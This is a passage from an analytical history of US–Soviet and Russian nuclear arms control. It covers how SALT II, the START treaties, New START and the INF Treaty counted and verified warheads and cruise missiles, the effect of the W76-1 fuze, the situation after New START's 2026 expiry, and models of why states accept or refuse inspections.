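General Edward Rowny, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks, still thought the treaty was a bad deal. In an oral history, he said the Soviet Union led by three to one in ICBM warheads and three and a half to one in throw-weight, and had caught up in accuracy. He partly blamed American choices, since Minuteman missiles carried only one or three warheads. His comparison leaves out submarines, where the United States was far ahead, but he was right that SALT II would not remove the Soviet lead on land.

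### What counted as a new missile

SALT II allowed each country to test and deploy one new type of light ICBM, with at most ten warheads. An ICBM counted as new if it differed from those already flown in its number of stages or type of fuel, or by more than 5 percent in length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight. Once a country had tested its new type 25 times, or was ready to deploy it, the country could not change the missile's size or weight by more than 5 percent.

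The list of changes that made a missile a new type did not include accuracy. Suppose a warhead has a 50 percent chance of destroying a silo. If better guidance halves its typical miss distance, that chance rises to 94 percent under the standard approximation used earlier, but the missile still counts as the old type.

SALT II also tightened two loose definitions in SALT I. A country could now increase a silo's volume by at most 32 percent, the increase that comes from widening it by 15 percent without digging deeper. A heavy missile was now one larger than the heaviest light missile that either country had in service. The heaviest light missile was the Soviet SS-19, which the Americans had tried to prevent in 1972 with their own definition of a heavy missile.

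Both countries used their one permitted new type on a missile with ten warheads, the American MX and the Soviet SS-24. In 1983 a presidential commission led by Brent Scowcroft, a retired general, recommended that the United States also build a small missile with a single warhead, which would have made each silo a less tempting target. But the MX was already the one new type the treaty allowed, so the treaty was an obstacle to building the safer missile.

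The Soviet Union began flying a second missile in 1983, the single-warhead SS-25, and said it was a modernized version of the SS-13, a missile from the 1960s. The Americans calculated that its throw-weight exceeded the SS-13's by much more than 5 percent. The Soviets replied that the Americans had left some equipment out when they calculated the older missile's payload. The dispute was about tests that had taken place before the two sides agreed on how to measure throw-weight.

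Another dispute concerned telemetry, the radio signals a missile sends to engineers during a test. SALT II allowed a country to encrypt these signals unless doing so impeded verification. A government that complained would have to identify the signals it needed, which would reveal something about what it could intercept and understand.

### A treaty that nobody ratified

Carter sent the treaty to the Senate four days after signing it. In a speech to Congress quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *SALT II*, he called it an indispensable step towards much deeper cuts. On 3 January 1980, after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, he asked the Senate to delay its debate, and it never voted on the treaty. The Soviet Union did not ratify it either.

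Carter and Brezhnev, and later Ronald Reagan, nevertheless promised restraint as long as the other side reciprocated. The Soviet Union never made the cut to 2,250 and Reagan accused it of several violations, so the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation is too generous in saying that both countries honoured the terms until 1986. Still, the ceilings influenced decisions. In 1985, Reagan chose to retire a Poseidon submarine because a new Trident submarine would otherwise have taken the United States over the limit of 1,200 MIRV missiles.

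In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would base its forces on the Soviet threat and no longer on the SALT limits. That November the country exceeded the 1,320 ceiling by equipping another B-52 with cruise missiles.

### START I's attributed warheads

START I, which George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in July 1991, limited the number of warheads as well as launchers. Each country could have up to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, with no more than 4,900 of those warheads on ballistic missiles.

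The parties attributed a number of warheads to each type of missile instead of counting those on every missile, so each Minuteman III counted as three, each Trident II as eight and each SS-18 as ten. Inspectors could examine up to ten missiles a year to check that none carried more than its attributed number.

This method was a problem for a country that wanted to remove warheads without scrapping missiles. START I let each side lower the number attributed to some missiles by up to 1,250 warheads in total, a practice known as *downloading*. A side that removed more than two warheads from a missile had to destroy the platform that held them and fit a smaller one. This made it harder to put the warheads back quickly, though a country could still do so in time.

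START I also limited the total throw-weight of each country's missiles, the weight they could carry, to 3,600 metric tons, about 46 percent below the Soviet level of 1990. The United States was already well under that limit. The Soviet Union also had to halve its force of SS-18s to 154.

A cap on payload limits the number and weight of warheads together, however a designer divides the payload. But greater accuracy can offset the cap in an attack on silos. Halving a warhead's explosive power reduces the distance at which it can destroy a silo by about 21 percent, so a warhead that lands 21 percent closer is as effective as before.

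### START II's ban on MIRV missiles in silos

In January 1993 Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, signed START II, which would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads. It would also have banned every SS-18 and all land-based missiles with more than one warhead, ending the exchange advantage that made MIRVs dangerous.

START II's ban on multiple-warhead missiles applied only on land. Each country could keep up to 1,750 warheads on submarines, where the United States already had much of its force. Russia had most of its warheads on land-based missiles, so it would have had to build hundreds of new single-warhead missiles to reach the permitted total, at a time when it could barely afford ten a year. The United States could meet the terms mostly by removing warheads from its Minuteman III missiles, and it could later put them back.

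The US Senate approved START II in January 1996. The Russian parliament delayed its approval until April 2000 amid disputes over the treaty's cost, NATO's expansion and American plans for missile defence. A 1997 protocol had moved the deadline for the cuts from 2003 to the end of 2007. Russia would not bring the treaty into force until the United States approved the protocol and several agreements preserving the ABM Treaty, but the Senate never voted on them. The United States left the ABM Treaty on 13 June 2002, and Russia declared the next day that it was no longer bound by START II.

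The United States carried out much of the ban anyway. It retired its last MX in 2005 and finished reducing every Minuteman III to one warhead in 2014. Russia kept its MIRV missiles and began deploying a new one, the Yars, around 2010.

### New START's inspected count

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010. Its limit of 1,550 deployed warheads covered those actually on deployed missiles, plus one for each deployed bomber. The count for the same weapon could therefore be very different under New START than under earlier treaties.

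| Weapon | SALT II | START I | New START |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minuteman III loaded with one warhead | 1 MIRV launcher | 3 warheads, unless formally downloaded | 1 warhead |
| Trident II loaded with four | 1 MIRV launcher | 8 warheads, unless formally downloaded | 4 warheads |
| SS-18 loaded with ten | 1 MIRV launcher | 10 warheads | 10 warheads |
| B-52 able to carry 20 cruise missiles | 1 launcher, under the 1,320 ceiling | 10 warheads | 1 warhead |

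In a missile inspection, the host country told the inspectors how many warheads were on each missile at the base. The inspectors picked one missile, and the host opened it with a cover over the warheads that hid their design but not their number. A government that understated its warheads would have risked being caught at each inspection. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020.

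The count was less exact for bombers. When the Pentagon announced its planned force, Lewis (2010), in *Is 720 the new 700?*, made a "wild guess" at how the 1,550 warheads would be divided, with 420 on Minuteman missiles, about 1,070 on Tridents and 60 for bombers. Hans Kristensen and his colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists estimate that the United States has about 300 weapons at its bomber bases, according to Topwar's *Ядерный арсенал США, 2026 год*, a Russian summary of their work.

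New START did not ban MIRVs, and its separate cap on launchers gave Russia a reason to use them. In September 2022 Russia declared 1,549 warheads on 540 deployed missiles and bombers, an average of 2.9 each, while the United States declared 1,420 on 659, or 2.2 each. Russia could afford fewer missiles, so it put more warheads on each.

### The W76-1 fuze

While the warhead count fell, the Navy made its most numerous warhead, the W76, much better at destroying silos. The W76 has a yield of about 100 kilotons and flies on Trident submarine missiles. From 2009 the Navy received a refurbished version, the W76-1, with a new fuze, the device that controls when the warhead explodes. *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability* (Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol, 2017) explains how the fuze works.

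A 100-kiloton warhead destroys a silo if it explodes anywhere inside a dome-shaped space above and around the silo. The old fuze set off the warhead at a preset height, so a warhead flying slightly too far could pass through this space before exploding. The new fuze measures its altitude by radar 60 to 80 kilometres up. If the warhead is higher than it should be, it will overshoot, so the fuze sets it off earlier, while it is still above the silo.

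A warhead that falls short may hit the ground before it reaches this space, and changing the detonation height cannot correct that. The Navy can compensate by aiming past the silo by roughly the missile's typical miss distance of 100 metres. Most warheads then overshoot, which the fuze can correct.

Kristensen and colleagues estimate that about half of the warheads with the old fuze would destroy a silo built to withstand 10,000 pounds per square inch, compared with 86 percent of those with the new fuze. They count 136 Russian silos containing missiles. The following results use these figures and assume that every warhead arrives and works.

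| Attack on 136 silos | Old fuze | New fuze |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silos destroyed with one warhead aimed at each | 68 | 117 |
| Silos destroyed with two aimed at each | 102 | 133 |
| Warheads needed to destroy 133 | about 770 | 272 |

According to the paper, the fuze triples killing power, because about three old warheads were needed to match one new one. The last row supports this, but with one warhead aimed at each silo the gain is only about 1.7 times. The fuze also matters less against softer targets. For those built to withstand 2,000 pounds per square inch, which according to the paper covers almost all hardened targets, the chance of destroying the target rises from 83 to 99 percent.

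The United States had 506 of the new warheads on its submarines in 2017, so aiming two at each Russian silo would have used just over half of them. Such an attack would not have disarmed Russia, which also had missiles on submarines and on trucks that could leave their garrisons. But the threat gave Russia another reason to launch its silo missiles on warning, and by one estimate it would have 15 minutes or less to decide.

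The National Nuclear Security Administration, which builds American warheads, maintains that the refurbishment "does not provide new military capabilities". Physics Today's *Did a warhead's refurbishment enhance its military capabilities?* (2017) contrasts this with a Pentagon budget document describing the fuze as adding the ability to destroy hard targets. George Nanos, the admiral in charge of the Navy's missiles, had made the same point in 1997. The agency can argue that the explosive is unchanged and that another submarine warhead, the W88, could already destroy silos. But its claim is hard to reconcile with the change to the W76, which previously threatened mainly soft targets. Kristensen and colleagues say that only about a fifth of American submarine warheads could destroy hardened targets before the new fuze, and that all of them could afterwards.

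START II never took effect, but it encouraged planners to improve the W76's fuze. The treaty would have retired the MX, the Air Force's best weapon against silos, and the Navy had only 400 W88s. A 1994 government study found that with a better fuze, fewer warheads could cover the same Russian targets. The planned cap on warheads thus made accuracy more valuable, much as McNamara's ceiling on launchers had made MIRVs more valuable.

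New START's inspectors could count W76-1 warheads but could not have detected the fuze, which sits in the tip of the warhead's cone, under the cover. The treaty did not restrict the fuze either.

### After February 2026

The two countries extended New START in 2021 for five years, the most it allowed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation but promised to keep to the numerical limits and give notice of missile launches. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump called this a good idea, but according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) he turned the offer down, and his secretary of state asked for a new kind of agreement that included China. New START expired on 5 February 2026.

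Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the United States and Russia talked. By December there were still no negotiations.

The quickest way for either country to expand its force is to put more warheads on the missiles it already has. In February the US Air Force's Global Strike Command said it was ready, if ordered, to do this with the Minuteman III and to restore nuclear weapons to all its B-52s. Kommersant's *США готовы установить дополнительные ядерные боеголовки на ракеты Minuteman III* notes that 400 of these missiles each carry one warhead and that 30 of the 76 B-52s are equipped only for conventional weapons. Il Giornale's *Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico* adds that some of the missiles would first need a new bus. The Navy could also reopen the four missile tubes it closed on each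 of its 14 Ohio-class submarines to meet the treaty's limits.

Kristensen and his colleagues estimated that in early 2026 the United States had about 1,370 warheads on ballistic missiles and about 1,930 warheads of all kinds in storage. If each Minuteman III went back to carrying three warheads and 240 Tridents went back to carrying eight each, the missiles would carry 3,120 in total. The United States could therefore more than double the number of warheads on its missiles without building new launchers, as it did in the 1970s, though refitting the Minuteman force would take years and a heavier load shortens a missile's range.

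A planned cut in submarine launchers makes it more attractive to put more warheads on each missile. Howard (2026), a US Navy officer, warns in *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* that replacing the Ohio class with twelve new Columbia-class submarines, each with 16 tubes, will cut launchers by 43 percent. She measures the cut from the original 336 tubes; measured from the 280 still working, it is 31 percent. With eight warheads on every missile, the 192 new tubes could hold 1,536 warheads, more than the Navy is thought to deploy now.

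China's new silos also add targets. Theodore Postol, one of the three who described the fuze, argues in Responsible Statecraft that W76 warheads could now attack the more than 300 missile silos China has been building. Two warheads for each would take at least 600, and adding the 272 for Russia's silos as of 2017 brings the total to at least 872, almost as many as the 890 warheads on American submarines that year. A planner who wanted to cover both countries' silos and still have warheads for other targets would have to load more on each missile.

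There is little sign so far that the United States has acted on these preparations. In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, told Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, that Washington was not yet officially discussing an increase, though it was ready to use its reserve.

Russia says it will keep to the old limits, according to Kommersant's *Гатилов*, but outsiders can no longer verify this. Topwar's *Российский ядерный арсенал в 2026 году* cites an estimate by Kristensen's group that Russia had about 892 warheads on land-based missiles and 704 on submarines in March 2026. The total of 1,596 is slightly over the New START limit of 1,550. The estimate is too uncertain to show a breach, but inspectors could have checked while the treaty was in force.

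China has never accepted a limit on warheads. By 2015 it had put MIRVs on some of its large DF-5 silo missiles, and American officials expect its newer DF-41 to carry several warheads. In *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, Kang puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads and reports that China wants the United States and Russia to cut theirs substantially before it accepts limits.

The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, and Xi Jinping proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis channel. Neither proposal concerned the number of warheads on a missile. Abdalla (2026), in *Trump invokes Yalta talks as he outlines vision*, reported the next day that Trump doubted whether the United States would reduce its arsenal.

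The Arms Control Association wants the three countries, along with Britain and France, to freeze the size of their nuclear forces and pledge not to add warheads to existing missiles. Satellites could check a freeze on silos and submarines. SALT II's rule about tests could not verify the pledge, because the Minuteman III and the Trident II have both already flown with several warheads. To verify it, the five governments would have to let inspectors look under the nose cones, which China has never allowed.

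## Cruise missiles and other weapons that serve two purposes

SALT II's negotiators could identify a MIRV missile from its flight tests and find it in its silo. Neither method worked well for the cruise missile, a small pilotless jet that the United States began developing in 1972. Huisken's *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control* (1980) points out that observers could not reliably determine its range or warhead, and therefore its role, by examining it, watching its tests or noting what carried it.

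### One missile, several versions

The naval version, Tomahawk, was 21 inches in diameter, so a submarine could fire it from a torpedo tube. The versions launched from aircraft and trucks had the same engine and guidance system.

All of them flew at about 530 miles an hour, less than 200 feet above the ground. Huisken gives the missile a radar cross-section of 0.05 square metres, about the same as a seagull's, compared with 50 for a B-52 bomber. The distance at which a radar can detect an object grows with the fourth root of the object's cross-section, so a radar that could detect a B-52 at 200 miles would detect the missile at about 36. At low altitude, hills and the curve of the earth would often hide the missile until it was even closer.

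The missile's computer stored up to 20 maps of land height along parts of its route, made from satellite measurements. As the missile crossed each mapped area, a radar altimeter measured the ground below, and the computer compared the readings with the map and corrected the course. Huisken reports test flights of more than 2,000 miles and an expected accuracy of 100 to 300 feet.

The Tomahawk was a *dual-capable system*, meaning it could carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. These figures for the versions the US Navy deployed in the 1980s are approximate.

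| Version | Warhead | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anti-ship | Conventional, 450 kg | 460 km |
| Land attack | Conventional, 450 kg | 1,300 km |
| Land attack | Nuclear, 130 kg | 2,500 km |

From outside, the three looked much alike. The nuclear warhead was lighter and smaller, which left more room for fuel. Range also depended on the flight path, because a missile burns more fuel in the dense air near the ground and detours around defences use up range. A short test flight proved little about a missile's maximum range, since engineers could load less fuel or end the flight early.

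### From bargaining chip to programme

Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, proposed the cruise missile within a month of signing SALT I. Huisken finds that neither Laird nor John Foster, his research director, had a convincing case for it. Laird wanted to show that the United States would match the Soviet buildup, and Foster worried that Soviet air defences might become able to shoot down ballistic warheads. Officials also wanted something to trade, because the Soviet Union had refused to discuss its own naval cruise missiles in SALT I and they doubted it would reconsider until the United States had comparable weapons. By most accounts Henry Kissinger saved the programme in 1973, when the Pentagon was ready to cut it, because he expected to bargain it away.

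By early 1975 Soviet negotiators were deeply worried about the cruise missile, but the Americans and their allies had begun to find uses for it. In 1976 the Navy's version became a weapon for a possible war in Europe, and work on a ground-launched version began in 1977. When President Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber that year, he relied on cruise missiles to keep the old B-52s useful. NATO governments wanted an answer to the SS-20, a new mobile Soviet missile. Each SS-20 carried three warheads, so 200 of them could cover as many targets as the 600 older missiles they were replacing.

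Some officials considered the difficulty of verification an advantage. James Schlesinger, who became defense secretary soon after Laird, told his British counterpart that "an attractive aspect of cruise missiles is that they increase the problems of verification", according to Green's book, as quoted in Talmadge and colleagues. The Navy planned to put two or three nuclear cruise missiles on each of nearly 100 attack submarines, or 200 to 300 in all, but Soviet planners could not rule out a full load of 20 on each, or about 2,000.

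American officials also calculated that the Soviet Union would have to spend $6–7 billion a year for ten years to defend itself. Huisken thinks this estimate was too high, because the Soviet Union had faced low-flying American bombers for years and was already building much of what it needed. The new SA-10 air-defence missile, the largest item in it, was a response to the B-1.

In Moscow in January 1976, Kissinger tried to trade limits on cruise missiles for limits on the Backfire bomber. The Pentagon objected, and President Ford, who was fighting Ronald Reagan for the Republican nomination, did not pursue it. An options paper in the Ford Library describes the easier course of leaving the Backfire and all cruise missiles of less than intercontinental range unlimited "for time being".

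The Americans had made a similar choice with MIRVs, when they were also ahead. Huisken found no evidence that officials had considered the balance once both sides had cruise missiles, even though the United States had been cutting its air defences. In February 1979 American officials revealed that the Soviet Union had been testing an air-launched cruise missile over about 750 miles.

### SALT II's rules for bombers

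The SALT II negotiators set a range threshold of 600 kilometres for cruise missiles. They defined range as the distance a missile could cover, flying as designed, until its fuel ran out, so a short test flight would not make it a short-range missile. If one missile of a type could fly farther than 600 kilometres, every missile of that type counted as long-range, unless the shorter-range ones looked different from outside. The rule covered both conventional and nuclear versions. A text published by CVCE, a Luxembourg archive of European documents, exempts unarmed drones that look different from cruise missiles and forbids either side to convert them into long-range cruise missiles.

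For air-launched missiles, the negotiators mainly counted the aircraft, which were large and used known airfields. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (American Presidency Project) classes any type of bomber equipped for long-range cruise missiles as a heavy bomber, and also counts each one towards a ceiling of 1,320 shared with MIRV missiles. A country therefore could not avoid the limits by converting airliners to carry cruise missiles, an option the United States was considering.

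A single airliner might have carried about 70 missiles, so the treaty also capped the average at 28 per bomber. No existing type of heavy bomber could carry more than 20. A country with 1,200 MIRV missiles could also have 120 bombers with cruise missiles under the ceiling. Those bombers could carry up to 3,360 cruise missiles in total, for example 20 on each of 100 B-52s and 68 on each of 20 airliners.

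These rules required each side to tell one aircraft from another in satellite photographs. Under an agreed statement reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, an aircraft built like a heavy bomber did not count as one if "functionally related observable differences" showed that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. A missing bomb bay would qualify, unlike a different coat of paint. The Soviet Union had 31 tankers based on one of its bombers and promised to give them such differences within six months of the treaty taking effect.

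Existing bombers without cruise missiles only had to look different in some way from those that carried them. Although the Senate never approved the treaty, the US Air Force added curved fairings where the wings met the fuselage on the B-52Gs that carried cruise missiles. The fairings served to identify the aircraft and had no part in launching the missiles.

Timing helped the negotiators, who were setting rules for a force that did not yet exist. Data agreed for the treaty and published by FAS show that in November 1978 neither country had any bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles. MIRVs, by contrast, were already deployed.

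The negotiators could not agree on a lasting limit for sea- and ground-launched cruise missiles. A separate protocol banned both countries from deploying those with ranges above 600 kilometres until the end of 1981, but allowed testing. Huisken reports that many Europeans feared political pressure would make the ban permanent. The ban delayed neither American missile, because neither was ready before it lapsed. In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 464 ground-launched cruise missiles, and the first reached Britain in November 1983.

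### The Backfire bomber

The Soviet Backfire bomber raised a similar question about purpose. The Soviet Union said it was a medium-range bomber for targets in Europe, Asia and nearby seas. American critics replied that it could reach the United States by refuelling in the air, or by flying one way and landing in a third country. American intelligence agencies disagreed among themselves about its range.

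If the treaty had counted the Backfire, the Soviet Union would have had to scrap a missile launcher or another bomber for each one once it reached the overall ceiling. Soviet negotiators refused to count it, and pointed out that the treaty also left out American aircraft in Europe that could strike Soviet territory. The two sides settled the matter outside the treaty. On 16 June 1979 Brezhnev gave Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union would not give the aircraft intercontinental range, by refuelling or in any other way, or increase its production rate. He confirmed that this meant a limit of 30 a year.

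At that rate the Soviet Union could add almost 200 Backfires before SALT II was due to expire at the end of 1985. The limit on production was still the more useful promise, since American satellites could watch the factory. The promise on range was harder to enforce because mechanics could have put back the refuelling probe that the Soviet Union removed. The cruise-missile rule offered some further protection. The Soviet Union had launched the missile from a Backfire in its 750-mile tests, and if it had equipped Backfires to carry the missile in service, all bombers of that type would have counted toward the treaty's limits.

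### START I and missiles at sea

The negotiators of START I returned to sea-launched cruise missiles in the 1980s, after the Tomahawk had entered service. The Soviet Union wanted a binding limit. The US Navy had a policy of neither confirming nor denying that a ship carried nuclear weapons, and did not want Soviet inspectors boarding its ships to check. It was also buying many more conventional Tomahawks than nuclear ones, and fired 288 of the conventional ones at Iraq in 1991.

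Detecting the warheads was technically possible. In July 1989 American scientists from the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private environmental group, measured the radiation from a nuclear cruise missile on the Soviet cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea. Soviet scientists in a passing helicopter also detected the warhead's neutrons from tens of metres away. But the detailed gamma-ray measurements revealed something about the warhead's composition, which weapons designers normally keep secret.

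In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union settled for political declarations outside START I. Each would announce every year how many nuclear sea-launched missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres it planned to deploy in each of the next five years, and neither would exceed 880. The declarations did not provide for inspections. The US Navy had planned to buy only 758 missiles, so the ceiling did not require any change. Voluntary withdrawals did far more than the ceiling. In September 1991 President Bush ordered nuclear Tomahawks off American ships, and the Soviet Union announced a similar withdrawal the next month.

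### The INF Treaty

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to give up all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and not to make or flight-test new ones. Despite its name, the treaty banned both nuclear and conventional missiles, so inspectors did not have to tell them apart.

| Missiles | Agreement | Limit | Means of checking |
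| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Air-launched, above 600 km | SALT II, 1979 | Number of bombers and average missiles on each | Satellites and other remote methods |
| Sea- and ground-launched, above 600 km | SALT II protocol, 1979 | No deployment until the end of 1981 | Satellites and other remote methods |
| Sea-launched, nuclear, above 600 km | START I declarations, 1991 | 880 for each country | None |
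| Ground-launched, 500–5,500 km, any warhead | INF Treaty, 1987 | Zero | Inspections for 13 years, plus satellites |

By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Both countries could remove and keep the warheads and guidance systems before destroying the missiles.

Because the ban covered only missiles launched from land, it encouraged both countries to put similar missiles on ships and aircraft. In October 2015, Russian ships in the Caspian Sea fired cruise missiles at targets in Syria about 1,500 kilometres away, a range the ban prohibited for missiles launched from land.

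The distinction between missiles launched from ships and from trucks also played a part in the INF Treaty's collapse. The treaty let a country test sea- or air-launched missiles from a fixed launcher on land. In 2018 the US director of national intelligence said that Russia had used this rule to fly a missile, the 9M729, well beyond 500 kilometres, and had then fired the same missile over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Russia replied that the missile's range was only 480 kilometres. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and even if they had continued, looking at a parked missile would not have shown how far it could fly. The United States withdrew in August 2019 and tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days later.

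### What inspectors may learn

Inspections might have settled some of these disputes, but governments seldom accept them. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of secret cheating cannot be the whole reason, because a state can show that it is complying by admitting inspectors. But inspectors may also learn things that would help their own government in a war or an arms race. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspection partly because it would reveal that some stocks of war material were dangerously low. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s although it had largely ended its weapons programmes. The inspectors wanted to see Saddam Hussein's palaces, among other sites, and the office that hid the programmes also protected him from coups.

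They set out the argument in a model. Let τ be the chance that the other side detects cheating in a given period, and λ the chance that the cheating succeeds in that period. S is the benefit both sides gain by avoiding an arms race or war, G is what the cheater gains from success compared with being caught, and k is the cost of trying. Leaving out the discount on future gains, a state can be persuaded to comply if

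[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward for complying multiplied by the chance of losing it. A state that cheats loses the reward if the other side detects the attempt or if the attempt succeeds, because success reveals the new weapons. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost. With the invented values S = 10, G = 50, k = 1 and λ = 0.1, the other side needs at least a 33 percent chance of detecting cheating to deter it. If λ doubles to 0.2, the required chance rises to 88 percent, so weapons that a state can build quickly need much closer monitoring.

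τ also has an upper limit, because if inspectors learn too much, their government may gain more by attacking or arming further than by keeping the agreement. When the minimum needed to deter cheating is higher than the maximum the inspected state can safely allow, no agreement is possible. If satellites and spies already provide the minimum, the parties don't need inspectors.

This fits the limits on cruise missiles fairly well. Satellites could watch bombers, and SALT II limited bombers without inspections. Inspecting sea-launched missiles would have meant boarding warships full of unrelated secrets, and the parties agreed only on declarations.

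The INF Treaty is one of the cases Coe and Vaynman use to test their argument. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then realized that it could not accept them at its own factories. The second round, which began in 1985, produced a narrower plan that let inspectors watch one missile plant continuously, using a sensor that would identify banned missiles leaving it without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders meanwhile concluded that their generals were resisting inspection mostly to hide waste and incompetence.

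That last change may have resulted from the desire for a treaty as much as it led to one. Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, had other reasons to seek a deal, and a leader who wants an agreement is likely to see less risk in it. In a 2026 book, Vaynman gives political change more weight, arguing that uncertainty from events such as a change of leader can lead states that expect deception to take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

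The model also assumes that both sides would want a limit if they could verify it safely. Schlesinger liked cruise missiles partly because the other side could not verify them, and the Navy wanted them for conventional wars. Safer inspections would not have removed either reason for wanting the missiles.

Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of zero needs closer monitoring than a higher cap. The INF Treaty's ban partly offset this difficulty because a single banned missile at a base or on a test range proved a violation, whereas under a cap inspectors would have had to count every missile.

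### Weapons with civilian counterparts

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, apply the same reasoning to 24 technologies with both military and civilian uses. They ask how easily outsiders can tell the military version from the civilian one, because that determines how closely inspectors must look. They also ask how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, because that determines how many other secrets inspectors might see.

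| | Few uses | Many uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements, with few obstacles | Warships, aircraft, cruise missiles: agreements with no inspections or restricted ones |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Satellites since 1970, drones, cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

When the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles in 1964, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans therefore wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets had grown larger. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites with making SALT I possible, while Vaynman and Volpe argue that missiles and space rockets had also become easier to tell apart. Both changes happened at about the same time, so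 it's difficult to separate their effects.

By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also damage it. In the 1978–79 talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The United States refused, but had trouble finding a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that compliance with a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify, and that inspections could expose sensitive information. Reagan's officials had little enthusiasm for such a ban, so their statements are weaker evidence of the difficulty than the failure of the talks under Carter, who had wanted one.

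Vaynman and Volpe correctly class cruise missiles as easy to distinguish from civilian aircraft, but negotiators had trouble telling nuclear versions from conventional ones. If the scheme is applied to that distinction instead, cruise missiles fall into the worst category for arms control, because the two versions looked alike and navies used them for many purposes. That would explain why START I produced only an unverified declaration on cruise missiles at sea. The INF Treaty avoided the problem by banning both versions, which meant giving up a useful conventional weapon.

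They also put AI in the worst cell and, like Péczeli, would rather restrict its use than its possession. Lamberth and Scharre think states might also limit features of AI-enabled weapons that outsiders can observe, such as size, weight or payload. SALT II relied on observable features of bombers in a similar way, but a bomber needed visible equipment to carry cruise missiles, while new software can change what a drone does without changing how it looks.

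## Banning tests and development

Several treaties have tried to stop weapons from improving by banning tests, or the development work that leads up to them. Such a ban needs a step that designers can't skip and that outsiders can see. Nuclear tests meet both conditions, because designers can't be sure that a new warhead works without exploding it, and instruments thousands of kilometres away can detect the explosion. By contrast, outsiders could learn little about a cruise missile from a short test flight. A ban on MIRV flight tests might have met both conditions, but Washington and Moscow never agreed on one. They did agree to restrict nuclear tests, missile defences and biological weapons.

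### The moratorium of 1958–61

In 1958 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes seven months of hurried tests between the first Soviet proposal and the pause. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 116 tests in 1958, up from 55 in 1957. It lists none in 1959 and three in 1960, all French.

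The American military wanted to resume testing. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Joint Chiefs thought the moratorium delayed weapons development and endangered the country. A panel led by James Fisk agreed that a ban could slow development, but wanted the government to weigh that risk against others.

On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it carried out 59 tests by the end of the year. Semyon Tsarapkin, a Soviet delegate, explained that the United States had been ahead in weapons development. A test ban tends to preserve any lead that exists when it begins, so the side that is behind has more reason to break it. The moratorium also left governments free to prepare for tests, and the Soviet Union could hardly have prepared 59 in a few weeks.

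### The number of inspections

Underground tests were the main obstacle to a permanent ban, because their tremors can look like those of small earthquakes. American negotiators wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors inside the Soviet Union. The two governments spent three years arguing about how many visits to allow.

| Date | Western demand, visits a year | Soviet offer, visits a year |
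| --- | --- | --- |
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12–20 | 0 |
| December 1962 | 8–10 | 2–3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2–3 |
| April 1963 | about 4 | 2–3 |
| July 1963 | none, for a partial ban | 0 |

The April figure comes from *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a press report in Papers Past that describes a Western idea to spread 30 visits over seven years.

Part of the quarrel over inspections was a misunderstanding. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted what he took to be an American offer of two to four inspection visits. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the only number his negotiator, Arthur Dean, had mentioned was eight to ten. Dean had held his conversations with the Soviets without an interpreter. Khrushchev answered that he thought inspection unnecessary and had offered two or three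 visits only to reach agreement.

The number of unidentified tremors mattered more than the number of visits. If inspectors choose k sites at random from n suspicious tremors, their chance of visiting the site of a single secret test is k/n. With 100 unidentified tremors a year, three visits give a 3 percent chance and seven give 7 percent, neither of which would deter much. With ten, the chances are 30 and 70 percent. Better seismometers could therefore do more than extra visits, by leaving fewer tremors unidentified. Kennedy complained that none of the three unmanned stations Khrushchev offered was in the main earthquake zones, where they would have been most useful for identifying tremors.

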